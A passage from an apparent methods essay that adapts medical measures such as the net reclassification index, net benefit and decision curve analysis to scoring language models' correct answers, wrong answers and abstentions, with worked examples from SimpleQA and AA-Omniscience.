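With three or more categories, every move between categories counts the same, regardless of how far it goes or what it leads to. Kerr and colleagues repeated the calcium analysis with a second cutoff at 3%, so that people were divided into low, medium and high risk. The index rose from 0.164 to 0.25, and its non-event half changed from −0.027 to +0.023.

The new model put 314 more healthy people in the low-risk category and 156 more in the high-risk category, and fewer in between. Suppose that medium risk leads to advice about diet and exercise, and high risk to drugs as well. If the harm of giving a healthy person needless drugs is more than about twice the benefit of sparing one the advice, the new model was worse for healthy people. The non-event NRI is positive either way. Kerr and colleagues advise against using the NRI with three or more categories.

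The same problem arises with language models, because their three outcomes have a natural order, from wrong to abstained to correct. An evaluator might count the questions that moved up this order and subtract those that moved down. In the invented example from the first section, 155 questions moved up and 65 moved down, a net gain of 90 out of 1,000. The quieter intervention, which only turned answers into abstentions, moved 135 up and 25 down, a net gain of 110. The count favors the quieter intervention even though both leave the user with the same numbers of correct and wrong answers. It does so only because going from wrong to correct counts as one move, although it is worth as much as two moves, one from wrong to abstained and one from abstained to correct.

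In *Extensions of net reclassification improvement calculations to measure usefulness of new biomarkers*, Pencina, D'Agostino and Steyerberg (2011) proposed a version without categories, which counts any rise or fall in predicted risk as a move. They considered it more objective and easier to compare across studies. It avoids arbitrary cutoffs, but it counts changes too small to affect anyone's treatment. In the calcium data, the category-free index was 0.378 for events and 0.319 for non-events, although the predicted risk for 53% of the non-events stayed within 1% of its old value. Kerr and colleagues also describe a hypothetical marker that scores 0.622 whether researchers add it to a worthless model or to one with an AUC of 0.99, which has almost no room for improvement.

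More seriously, the category-free index can make a useless marker look valuable. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (Hilden and Gerds, 2014) warned that poorly calibrated models, whose predicted risks don't match the observed rates, could appear better than they are. *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* (Pepe, Fang and colleagues, 2013) showed that the index is likely to be positive for a marker with no predictive information, even when researchers test the models on a large new dataset.

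For example, suppose 100 people have a 40% risk of falling ill and another 100 have a 10% risk, and the old model predicts these risks exactly. A new model exaggerates the difference, predicting 45% for the first group and 5% for the second.

| Group | Old prediction | New prediction | Events | Non-events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 40% | 45% | 40 | 60 |
| Lower risk | 10% | 5% | 10 | 90 |

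Of the 50 people who fall ill, 40 moved up and 10 moved down, so the event NRI is 0.6. Of the 150 who stay well, 90 moved down and 60 moved up, so the non-event NRI is 0.2. The total NRI is 0.8, even though the new model adds no information and its predictions are worse. Its AUC is unchanged because it ranks people in the same order. Its net benefit is the same at most thresholds and lower where the exaggeration changes who gets treated.

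Most evaluations of language models avoid this problem because they compare the models' answers, not the probabilities behind them. The problem would return if an evaluator gave credit for changes in a model's stated confidence. A new version that only pushed high confidence higher and low confidence lower would then look better at recognizing its own errors.

The usual significance test for the index is unreliable too. Pencina and colleagues' formula for the variance (the expected spread due to chance) treats each person's two predicted risks as fixed, but researchers often fit both models to the same data they use to compare them. In simulations, Kerr and colleagues got more reliable confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. For non-events in the calcium study, the category-free index had an interval of 0.294 to 0.344 with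 the published formula and 0.257 to 0.382 with bootstrapping. A developer who uses the same questions to set a filter's cutoff and to evaluate the filter will also be too confident in the result. Testing the finished filter on new questions avoids that mistake.

### Two equal scores for the filter

The filter that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA is a good place to try the index, because it resembles a medical decision rule. It never rewrites an answer, so whether the answer is right doesn't depend on the filter. Correct baseline answers can therefore serve as events, wrong ones as non-events, and releasing an answer as the equivalent of treatment. The baseline releases every answer, so the filter can only move answers down, and the index becomes

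NRI = share of wrong answers withheld − share of correct answers withheld.

For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter withheld about 19 of the 28 wrong answers per 100 questions and 10 of the 71 correct ones. This gives 0.68 − 0.14 = 0.54. For GPT-5 it withheld 30 of 44 wrong answers and 7 of 49 correct ones, which also gives 0.54. Here are the results for all four models, with the penalty for an error that is implicit in each index:

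| Model | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | NRI | Hidden penalty (L) | Gain in net benefit at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% | 0.54 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 14% | 0.54 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 68% | 27% | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.07 |

Rounding in the published scores could change each index by several hundredths, but it can't explain the differences in the last column. The filter was about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but GPT-5 had many more wrong answers to catch. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the filter was therefore worth about two and a half times as much on GPT-5 as on Gemini 3 Pro. It was also worth about twice as much on Grok 4 as on Gemini 3 Pro, even though Grok 4's index is much lower.

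The hidden penalty, t/(1 − t), is the number of correct baseline answers divided by the number of wrong ones, because the event rate in the derivation above is the model's accuracy on the questions it answers. The index therefore penalizes an error by Gemini 3 Pro more than twice as heavily as one by GPT-5, only because Gemini 3 Pro makes fewer errors.

The index could still be useful to someone who designs filters, because it measures how well a filter separates right answers from wrong ones, however often the underlying model errs. Diagnostic researchers have used the same calculation since 1950 as Youden's index. But a developer deciding where to install the filter also needs to know how many errors there are to catch.

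### Answers that change

Most interventions can change the answers themselves, and the medical analogy fails when they do. Whether a patient falls ill doesn't depend on which model made the prediction, but the old and new versions of a language model may answer the same question differently, one correctly and the other not. So an "event" under the old version may be a "non-event" under the new one.

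In the invented example, the new version withheld 120 of the 300 answers that had been wrong and 50 of the 600 that had been correct. The NRI, calculated as for the filter, is 0.40 − 0.083, or about 0.32. The 30 questions that went from wrong to correct contribute nothing, because the model released an answer both times. If those 30 answers had stayed wrong, the index would be the same, but the gain in net benefit at L = 1 would fall from 0.11 to 0.05. The index also leaves out the 10 questions that went from correct to wrong, which is the most harmful kind of change.

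Defining events by the new version's answers is worse, because the calculation then leaves out every question on which the new version abstained, including the 120 where it avoided an error. Of the new version's 575 correct answers, 5 are to questions on which the old version abstained, as are 5 of its 165 wrong answers, so the index is 5/575 − 5/165, or −0.02. The same transition table therefore gives +0.32 or −0.02, depending on which version's answers define an event.

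The index makes more sense when the questions alone determine the events. A request is harmful or harmless whichever model receives it, and the image questions in Zhang's test of ReFrain were answerable or unanswerable for every method. But the hidden weight is then the ratio of the two kinds of question in the test set. If Zhang had doubled the number of unanswerable questions, the implied penalty for answering one would have halved, although answering it would have done just as much harm.

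### Putting the weights back

Pencina, D'Agostino and Steyerberg also provided a way to repair the index, by including the relative costs of different mistakes. In their weighted NRI, s1 is the saving from flagging a person who would fall ill, and s2 is the saving from not flagging a person who would stay well. With two risk categories and the same symbols as before,

weighted NRI = s1 × r × e + s2 × (1 − r) × n.

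The ordinary NRI is the special case in which s1 is 1/r and s2 is 1/(1 − r), so the event rate determines both savings. The repair is to use the threshold instead, with s1 = 1/t and s2 = 1/(1 − t). This gives

weighted NRI = r × e / t + (1 − r) × n / (1 − t) = (change in net benefit) / t.

For the calcium score at a 10% threshold, the weighted NRI is about 0.039, less than a quarter of the unweighted value. For the filter at L = 1, where t is 0.5, it is 0.18 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5. Van Calster and colleagues showed that, at any one threshold, the weighted NRI and net benefit always give the same ranking of two models. But dividing by t makes values at different thresholds hard to compare, and Kerr and colleagues prefer to report the change in net benefit itself.

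Researchers could in principle also give every move between three or more risk categories its own weight, but Kerr and colleagues knew of nobody who had done it, because choosing so many weights is difficult. Weighting is easier with correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because the choice of L sets the values of all six moves, as in the first section. Adding up the values of all the moves gives the change in net benefit directly, including the moves from wrong to correct that the index leaves out.

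## One fixed penalty for every model and task

The implicit weight in the net reclassification index changes with the model and the test questions. The obvious remedy is to publish one penalty for a wrong answer and apply it to every model on every question. Wei and colleagues suggested this for SimpleQA, but acknowledged that the size of the penalty would be "somewhat arbitrary".

A fixed penalty is simple, makes scores comparable across models, and stops people from choosing the penalty after seeing the results. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% wrongly. The two models tie at a penalty of 9.3/24.7, or about 0.38. Someone who had seen these results could choose L = 0.3 to make GPT-4o win or L = 0.5 to make Claude win, and either choice would look reasonable.

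Published scores also influence how developers build models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize for these scores when choosing data, architectures and algorithms. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, defends its own penalty for wrong answers on similar grounds, arguing that without one, labs have a reason to train models to attempt every question.

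### Accuracy, examinations and the net score

Scoring by plain accuracy also fixes the penalty, at L = 0, which gives a threshold of zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations that feature on influential leaderboards and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. But WildBench grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10, and its suggested scores are 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. A model could therefore score higher by making something up than by saying "I don't know", which amounts to a negative penalty for errors.

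*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who bluff on exams because a blank earns nothing. Some exams discourage this with a penalty that makes a blind guess worth zero on average. A blind guess among k options is right with probability 1/k, so the penalty has to be 1/(k − 1) and the threshold is 1/k. Until 2016, for example, the American SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, which gives a threshold of 20%.

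This principle offsets the gain from lucky guesses and doesn't account for the harm errors cause. Blind guesses are almost never right on open-ended questions such as those in SimpleQA, so it would set the penalty there close to zero. Examinations are a good precedent for penalizing errors, but they don't help much in deciding how large the penalty should be.

The "net score" is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so L = 1 and the threshold is 50%. Anthropic uses it to report factual hallucinations in its Claude models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to one of the company's reports, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. That leaves 27.0% wrong, for a net score of about 33. At L = 3 the same answers would score −21, so even a clearly positive net score is no evidence that a model is fit for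 uses that penalize wrong answers more heavily.

A single penalty can also make two models look equivalent when the choice between them matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The extra correct answers must therefore have roughly equaled the extra wrong ones, which puts the break-even penalty close to 1. Someone who thinks an error does much less harm than a correct answer does good should prefer Mythos 5.1, and someone who thinks it does much more harm should prefer Mythos 5.

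### The Omniscience index

The best-known public score with a fixed penalty is probably the Omniscience index. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with a set of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. With c correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, the index is

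100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

This is the net score multiplied by 100, with partially correct answers scored the same as abstentions. Jackson and colleagues took the idea of a fixed penalty from the SimpleQA paper and set the penalty at 1 to match the reward for a correct answer.

Of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. A model that never answered would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation of the index, but it seems more like a finding about the models. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, 33 of the 36 did no better on these questions than a model that never answered.

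Scores have risen a lot since then. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Artificial Analysis has replaced many of the questions, so 67 and 4.8 aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new set than on the old one.

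Fable 5.2 now beats always abstaining at any penalty up to about 6.6. But at L = 9, it would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. Gemini 4 Carbon would probably do better at that penalty, because it gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get fully right (its "hallucination rate"). Even allowing for rounding, Carbon would beat Fable 5.2 at L = 9 if it got more than about 15% of all questions right.

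A fixed penalty doesn't fully prevent people from choosing a score after the fact, because the leaderboard has separate rankings for the index, accuracy and the hallucination rate. *Behold Mythos!* notes that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, came first on the index but 15th on the hallucination rate. Its developer could accurately cite the first ranking, and its critics the second.

The company's main ranking of models, its Intelligence Index, doesn't use the net score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This combination can penalize correct answers. Suppose a model answers 790 of 1,000 questions correctly and 120 wrongly, as Fable 5.2 roughly does. It earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 120/210) = 2.14 for avoiding hallucinations, for a total of 10.04.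 If it then turned ten of its abstentions into correct answers, it would earn 8.0 + 5 × (1 − 120/200) = 10.00. Its score would fall even though it made no new errors, because the same 120 errors would be a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

### The threshold hidden in the F-score

Wei and colleagues' own summary score for SimpleQA has a similar problem, though a milder one. Their F-score is the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers) of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and w is the share answered wrongly, it simplifies to

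F = 2c / (1 + c + w).

This formula contains no explicit penalty, but it implies one. Suppose that a model has answered C of N questions correctly and W wrongly, so that F = 2C / (N + C + W). It now answers one more question, with probability p of being right. The denominator rises by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, and the numerator rises by 2 if it is right. The expected new score is

(2C + 2p) / (N + C + W + 1),

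which is higher than F exactly when p > F/2. The threshold is therefore half of the model's own score, and since F can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed one half.

Wei and colleagues warned that the F-score always rewards a guess with a better than even chance of being right, a point they credit to Kalai. The threshold was much lower for the models they tested. Claude 3 Haiku had an F-score of 8.2%, so any guess with more than a 4.1% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. For o1-preview, which scored 44.8%, the threshold was 22.4%. The F-score therefore sets the lowest standard for the models with the least knowledge. A model that always abstains scores zero, and the F-score is never negative, so it can't show that a model does more harm than one that always abstains. Newer tests also use the F-score, including the one in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge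 Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025).

The moving threshold matters when an evaluator uses the F-score to judge an intervention. Here are three scores for Kalai and colleagues' filter, which abstains when a model's two answers disagree:

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | F-score, before and after | Net score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.43, 0.52 |
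| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.07, 0.14 |

The filter lowered accuracy and raised the net score for all four models. It raised the F-score for GPT-5, lowered it for Grok 4 and made no clear difference for the other two. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both started with an F-score of about 0.5, at which withholding answers raises the score only if fewer than about 25% of them are correct. About 19% of GPT-5's withheld answers were correct (7 of 37 per 100 questions), compared with about 29% of Grok 4's (13 of 45).

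### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini under four scores

The comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA also depends on the choice of score. GPT-5-mini gave slightly fewer correct answers but far fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher at any penalty above about 0.08.

| Score | Threshold | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (L = 0) | 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 0 |
| F-score | 10% for o4-mini, 12% for GPT-5-mini | 20.9 | 23.4 | 0 |
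| SAT-style penalty (L = 0.25) | 20% | 1.4 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Net score (L = 1) | 50% | −56.2 | −4.8 | 0 |

o4-mini comes out ahead only on accuracy. A developer could therefore choose between the two models without settling on an exact penalty, as long as everyone agreed that it should be at least a tenth of the value of a correct answer.

The size of the penalty matters much more for deciding whether to use either model on questions like these than it did for ranking the two. With the SAT's penalty, both models are worth using, although o4-mini only barely is. With the net score, both are worse than always abstaining, even though GPT-5-mini leads o4-mini by 51 points.

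### An acronym and an elevator

The main objection to a fixed penalty is that the harm of an error depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. If a model is 60% sure of its answer in both cases, the net score gives each answer an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should answer both. That seems fine for the acronym. But if overloading the elevator would do 99 times as much harm as a correct answer would do good, the expected value of the elevator answer is 0.6 − 0.4 × 99 = −39.

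In other settings, a penalty of 1 is too high. Artificial Analysis accepts that attempts that might fail can be useful in coding, where a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Developers who optimized for the net score would get a model that uses the same 50% confidence threshold on every task, which is too cautious for some tasks and not cautious enough for others.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a threshold of 50%, though not right for every question, is "arguably superior" to the present threshold of zero. Many users have a true penalty L of 1 or more, and for them the net score ranks any two models correctly whenever accuracy does. The difference between the two models' net benefits is a straight-line function of L, so it can change sign only once as L rises. If the sign is the same at zero, the penalty accuracy uses, and at the user's own penalty, it must also be the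 same at 1, the penalty the net score uses. The net score can also be right where accuracy is wrong, so these users never do worse by switching to it.

The argument works for an elevator company even though its true penalty is far above 1, but it fails for users whose true penalty is below 1. For example, a quiz writer who checks every answer anyway might set the penalty for an error at 0.3 of a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues' filter removed 10 correct answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions from Gemini 3 Pro, so for this writer it is worth −10 + 0.3 × 19 = −4.3 correct answers. The writer should therefore reject the filter. Judging it by accuracy would lead to the same decision, but judging it by the net score would lead to adopting it.

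A smaller fixed penalty would protect more people from this kind of mistake. At L = 0.25, the guarantee covers everyone whose true penalty is at least 0.25, including the quiz writer. But a smaller penalty also corrects fewer of the mistakes that come from ranking models by accuracy. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tie at a penalty of 0.38, so a score with L = 0.25 still ranks GPT-4o higher, as accuracy does. An elevator company that relied on this score would choose GPT-4o, which answered 61% of the questions wrong, over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 36% wrong.

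## Plotting the result for a range of penalties: decision curves

The quiz writer and the elevator company need different penalties, so no single score can serve both. An evaluator can instead plot net benefit across many penalties, and each reader can find the result at their own penalty. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced this kind of plot for medical risk models in *Decision curve analysis*. The usual measures of accuracy did not account for the consequences of a prediction. Full decision analyses often required researchers to collect more data, whereas this method needs only the data on which they test the model.

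### Deciding whom to biopsy

The horizontal axis of the plot is the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. Vickers and Elkin assume that this threshold reflects how the patient weighs a missed disease against needless treatment. Someone with a threshold of 10% would accept nine needless treatments for each necessary one.

Prostate biopsies are a good example. Doctors often recommend one to men with a high level of prostate specific antigen (PSA) in their blood, but most of these men have no cancer or a kind that doesn't need treatment. The procedure is unpleasant and can cause infection. Vickers and colleagues imagine 100 such men, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer, and a new blood marker that is positive in 72 of them. If only those 72 have a biopsy, doctors find 22 cancers and perform 50 unnecessary biopsies. If all 100 have one, doctors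 find 25 cancers and perform 75 unnecessary biopsies. So the marker spares 25 healthy men a biopsy but misses three cancers. Here is the net benefit of each policy, in cancers found per 100 men:

| Threshold | Unnecessary biopsies that cancel out one cancer found | Biopsy all | Biopsy if marker is positive | Biopsy none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 21.1 | 19.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 0 |
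| 20% | 4 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these values at every threshold in a plausible range. The plot includes "biopsy all" and "biopsy none" (in general, "treat all" and "treat none") because doctors could follow either policy without a marker. The policy with the highest line at a given threshold is best for patients with that threshold. Here the lines for the marker and "biopsy all" cross at about 11%, because 3 of the 28 men whom the marker spares a biopsy have cancer. A man who is very worried about cancer should therefore skip the marker and have the biopsy, while one who strongly dislikes medical procedures should rely on the marker.

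Decision curves have a reputation for being hard to read. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg mention presenters who showed one and then admitted they didn't understand it. The guide suggests relabeling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference".

### The test tradeoff

The strategy with the highest line isn't always worth using, because a test has drawbacks of its own. Researchers compared two risk models using data on 3,616 patients, 313 of whom had high-grade prostate cancer. One model used PSA and a rectal examination, and the other also used two measurements from an ultrasound scan. The scan raised net benefit by 0.0114, equivalent to finding 1.1 more high-grade cancers per 100 men with no extra unnecessary biopsies. Doctors would therefore have to scan about 88 men (1/0.0114) for each additional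 high-grade cancer found, a number called the test tradeoff.

Finding one extra cancer per 88 scans is equivalent to avoiding one unnecessary biopsy for every 10 scans, because at a threshold of 10%, finding one cancer is worth avoiding nine unnecessary biopsies. Deciding whether 88 scans are too many requires a judgment about the scan that the decision curve doesn't provide.

Researchers can also make that judgment in advance. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many tests a doctor would perform to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer for an MRI scan is 30, the "test harm" is 1/30, or 0.033, and the researchers subtract it from the model's net benefit at every threshold. A gain of 0.0114 is too small to offset that harm, but it might be enough to justify a cheap blood test. *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* (2022) describes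 a case in which doctors would have to measure cholesterol in over 300 patients to avoid one invasive heart procedure, and judges that worthwhile for a cholesterol measurement but not for an MRI scan.

### From patients to questions

When we apply the method to a language model, answering a question corresponds to treating a patient, and a question the model would answer correctly corresponds to a patient who has the disease.

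| Biopsy | Language model |
|---|---|
| Cancer found (true positive) | Correct answer |
| Unnecessary biopsy (false positive) | Wrong answer |
| Cancer missed (false negative) | Abstention when the answer would have been correct |
| Healthy man spared a biopsy (true negative) | Abstention when the answer would have been wrong |
| Biopsy all | Answer every question |
| Biopsy none | Always abstain |

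With these substitutions, the medical formula for net benefit is identical to the one in the first section, because t / (1 − t) is the penalty L. In both, the reference policy that does nothing scores zero.

However, the plausible thresholds tend to lie at opposite ends of the axis. Missing an aggressive cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy, so thresholds for biopsy are low and the policy to beat is usually "biopsy all". When a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, thresholds are above 50%, and the policy to beat is often to always abstain.

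### The curve for the filter

The filter that abstains when a model's two answers disagree is a good test of the method. Here are some points on the curves for Gemini 3 Pro. These values and all the thresholds below come from the rounded scores that Kalai and colleagues published.

| Threshold (t) | Penalty (L) | Without filter | With filter | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0 |
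| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.13 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.81 | −0.20 | 0 |

On a graph, the line for the unfiltered model starts higher, at 0.71, but falls faster because that model gives more wrong answers. It crosses the filtered model's line at a threshold of 0.34 and drops below zero at 0.72. The filtered model's line stays above zero until 0.87. So the unfiltered model is best below 0.34, the filtered model is best between 0.34 and 0.87, and always abstaining is best above 0.87.

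The other three models follow the same pattern. Each range in the table shows how far rounding in the published scores could move the threshold.

| Model | Filter becomes best at | Range allowed by rounding | Always abstaining becomes best at | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.34 | 0.32 to 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
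| Grok 4 | 0.29 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.17 to 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.62 to 0.64 |

By the rules in the first section, the filter is best over the range from the accuracy of the answers it withholds to the accuracy of those it releases. For Gemini 3 Pro, about 34% of withheld answers were correct (10 of every 29), as were about 87% of released ones (61 of every 70). A filter that better separated right answers from wrong ones would be best over a wider range.

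Kalai and colleagues scored the models at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and noted that the filter lowers plain accuracy but helps at 0.5 and above. In that statement they compared the filtered model only with the unfiltered one. The curves also cover the thresholds between 0 and 0.5, where all four crossing points lie. At 0.9 the filter improves every model's score, but all four would still score higher by answering nothing.

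The filter also has a test tradeoff, because it needs two answers and a consistency check where the unfiltered model needs one answer. At L = 1 it raises Gemini 3 Pro's net benefit by 0.09, so a developer has to filter about 11 questions to gain the equivalent of one correct answer, compared with about 4 for GPT-5. The number rises steeply near the crossing point. At a threshold of 0.4, a developer would have to filter about 37 of Gemini 3 Pro's questions for the same gain.

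### Choosing the range in advance

A decision curve gives a clear recommendation only if one policy is best throughout the plausible range. If a company's plausible thresholds run from 0.4 to 0.8, the filter is the best policy for Gemini 3 Pro. If they run from 0.8 to 0.95, the filter is best for some of the company's users and always abstaining is best for the others. Someone who chose the range after seeing the curves could therefore pick one that supports the conclusion they wanted.

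Vickers and colleagues start a decision curve by choosing the range of thresholds to plot, because some thresholds would be unrealistic for any doctor or patient. In their example, a urologist would perform at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which gives a personal threshold of about 10%, and has colleagues who would act at 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, because that is roughly the rate of high-grade cancer among all 70-year-olds and because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk was above 20%, so the plot runs from 5% to 20%. A statistical model that combines several measurements has the highest net benefit throughout that range, so doctors can adopt it without agreeing on which threshold is correct.

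Vickers and colleagues accept that the weights are still subjective, but say the evaluator needs only a rough idea of which thresholds are reasonable, since anyone can vary the threshold and see whether the conclusion changes. They also argue that if doctors had no idea at all, a risk model would be useless anyway, because nobody can act on a patient's 40% risk without knowing whether that is high or low.

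This last reply is convincing for risk models but weaker for language models. A doctor must compare the 40% with something before acting, while a chatbot's user can act on an answer without thinking about a threshold. A filter can also run for years without anyone naming the penalty it implies. The first reply applies well to language models. A developer who can say only that the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6 already knows enough to want the filter on all four models.

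### A fixed policy and a movable threshold

Reading a language model's curve as if it were a clinical one can be misleading. In medicine, the risk model's recommendations change with the threshold, so each point on the curve describes a different set of decisions. At a threshold of 5%, doctors biopsy every man whose predicted risk is at least 5%, and at 20%, only those whose risk is at least 20%.

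A deployed language model usually has one abstention policy, so its answers don't depend on the threshold the evaluator chooses. *Reproducing the experiments*, the instructions for the code behind the filter experiment, therefore tells researchers to collect the closed-rubric answers once and rescore them at each penalty. (The instructions list OpenAI's model as GPT-5.2, where the published paper has GPT-5.) The penalty for each wrong answer changes along the curve, but the number of wrong answers stays the same. The nearest medical equivalent is the blood marker, which selects the same 72 men at every threshold.

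This matters most at strict thresholds. Always abstaining beats the filtered Gemini 3 Pro above 0.87, but a stricter filter might change that. For example, requiring five matching answers instead of two could perhaps select a smaller set of answers that are right 95% of the time. The curve for the existing filter can't show whether such a set exists.

Confidence scores could show it. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and attaches a confidence to each answer, and that these confidences are accurate:

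| Confidence | Questions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |

A developer could release every answer, use a fixed filter that releases only answers with a confidence of at least 70%, or let each user set a threshold and release only answers whose confidence exceeds it.

| Threshold (t) | Release everything | Fixed filter at 70% | Movable threshold |
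|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.680 | 0.590 | 0.680 |
| 0.25 | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.593 |
| 0.5 | 0.360 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 0.75 | −0.280 | 0.260 | 0.320 |
| 0.9 | −2.200 | −0.400 | 0.200 |

The fixed filter matches the movable threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 and does worse everywhere else. At 0.9 its net benefit is negative, although the same model could have given 400 answers worth releasing. With accurate confidences, a movable threshold never scores below zero, because it releases an answer only when the expected benefit is positive.

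Noise is also harder to see on the fixed policy's curve, because every point uses the same two counts. On a clinical curve, the patients classified as positive change with the threshold, so noise shows up as bumps. In the cholesterol example, the gain in net benefit was 0.0005 at a threshold of 15%, zero at 20% and 0.0068 at 25%, and *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* attributes the dip to noise. If chance has inflated one of the fixed policy's counts, the whole curve is wrong but still smooth, so it needs confidence intervals as much as a clinical curve does.

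### When the confidence is wrong

A movable threshold works only if the confidences are accurate. Suppose that the 400 answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 80% of the time. At a threshold of 0.9 the system still releases them, and its net benefit is 0.320 − 9 × 0.080 = −0.40. A user who relied on the stated confidence would have been better off with no answers.

Language models have often been overconfident in this way. The Decoder reported that in the original tests on SimpleQA, every model's accuracy fell short of its stated confidence, and how often a model repeated an answer was also an imperfect guide to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. They also point out that good calibration isn't enough, because a model that is always wrong and always states a confidence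 of 0% is perfectly calibrated. On a decision curve, that model would score zero at every threshold, the same as a model that never answers.

Miscalibration can often be fixed without retraining the model. In the example, the developer could measure the accuracy of the "95%" answers on a separate set of questions and relabel them "80%". The system would then withhold them at a threshold of 0.9 and score zero instead of −0.40. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a line to the plot, called the upper envelope, to show how much such relabeling could gain. At each threshold, it shows the highest net benefit that any cutoff on the model's scores achieves. In their simulated data, the gap between the envelope and the model's own curve was substantial at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6. The envelope is somewhat optimistic because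 it uses the best cutoffs chosen after seeing the results.

If a developer expects some miscalibration but can't measure it, the best cutoff may differ from the user's threshold. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, look for the cutoff that minimizes worst-case regret, which is the most net benefit a decision-maker could lose by not using a better cutoff. In their example, a treatment has a threshold of 5% and a patient has a predicted risk of 4%. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the patient should not be treated. But if the prediction could be off by 10 percentage points, the true risk could be as high as 14% and can't be below zero, so the patient could gain more from treatment than they could lose. In tests on brain injury data, they found realistic cases in which their adjusted cutoff improved net benefit.

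By the same argument, a language model should be more cautious when the threshold is strict. Suppose the threshold is 95%, so L = 19, and an answer has a stated confidence of 96%. If the confidence could be off by 10 points, the true probability that the answer is correct lies between 86% and 100%. Releasing the answer is worth 1 in the best case and 0.86 − 19 × 0.14 = −1.8 in the worst. A developer who wants to limit the possible loss should withhold it, even though 96% is above the threshold.

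### Crossing curves and averages

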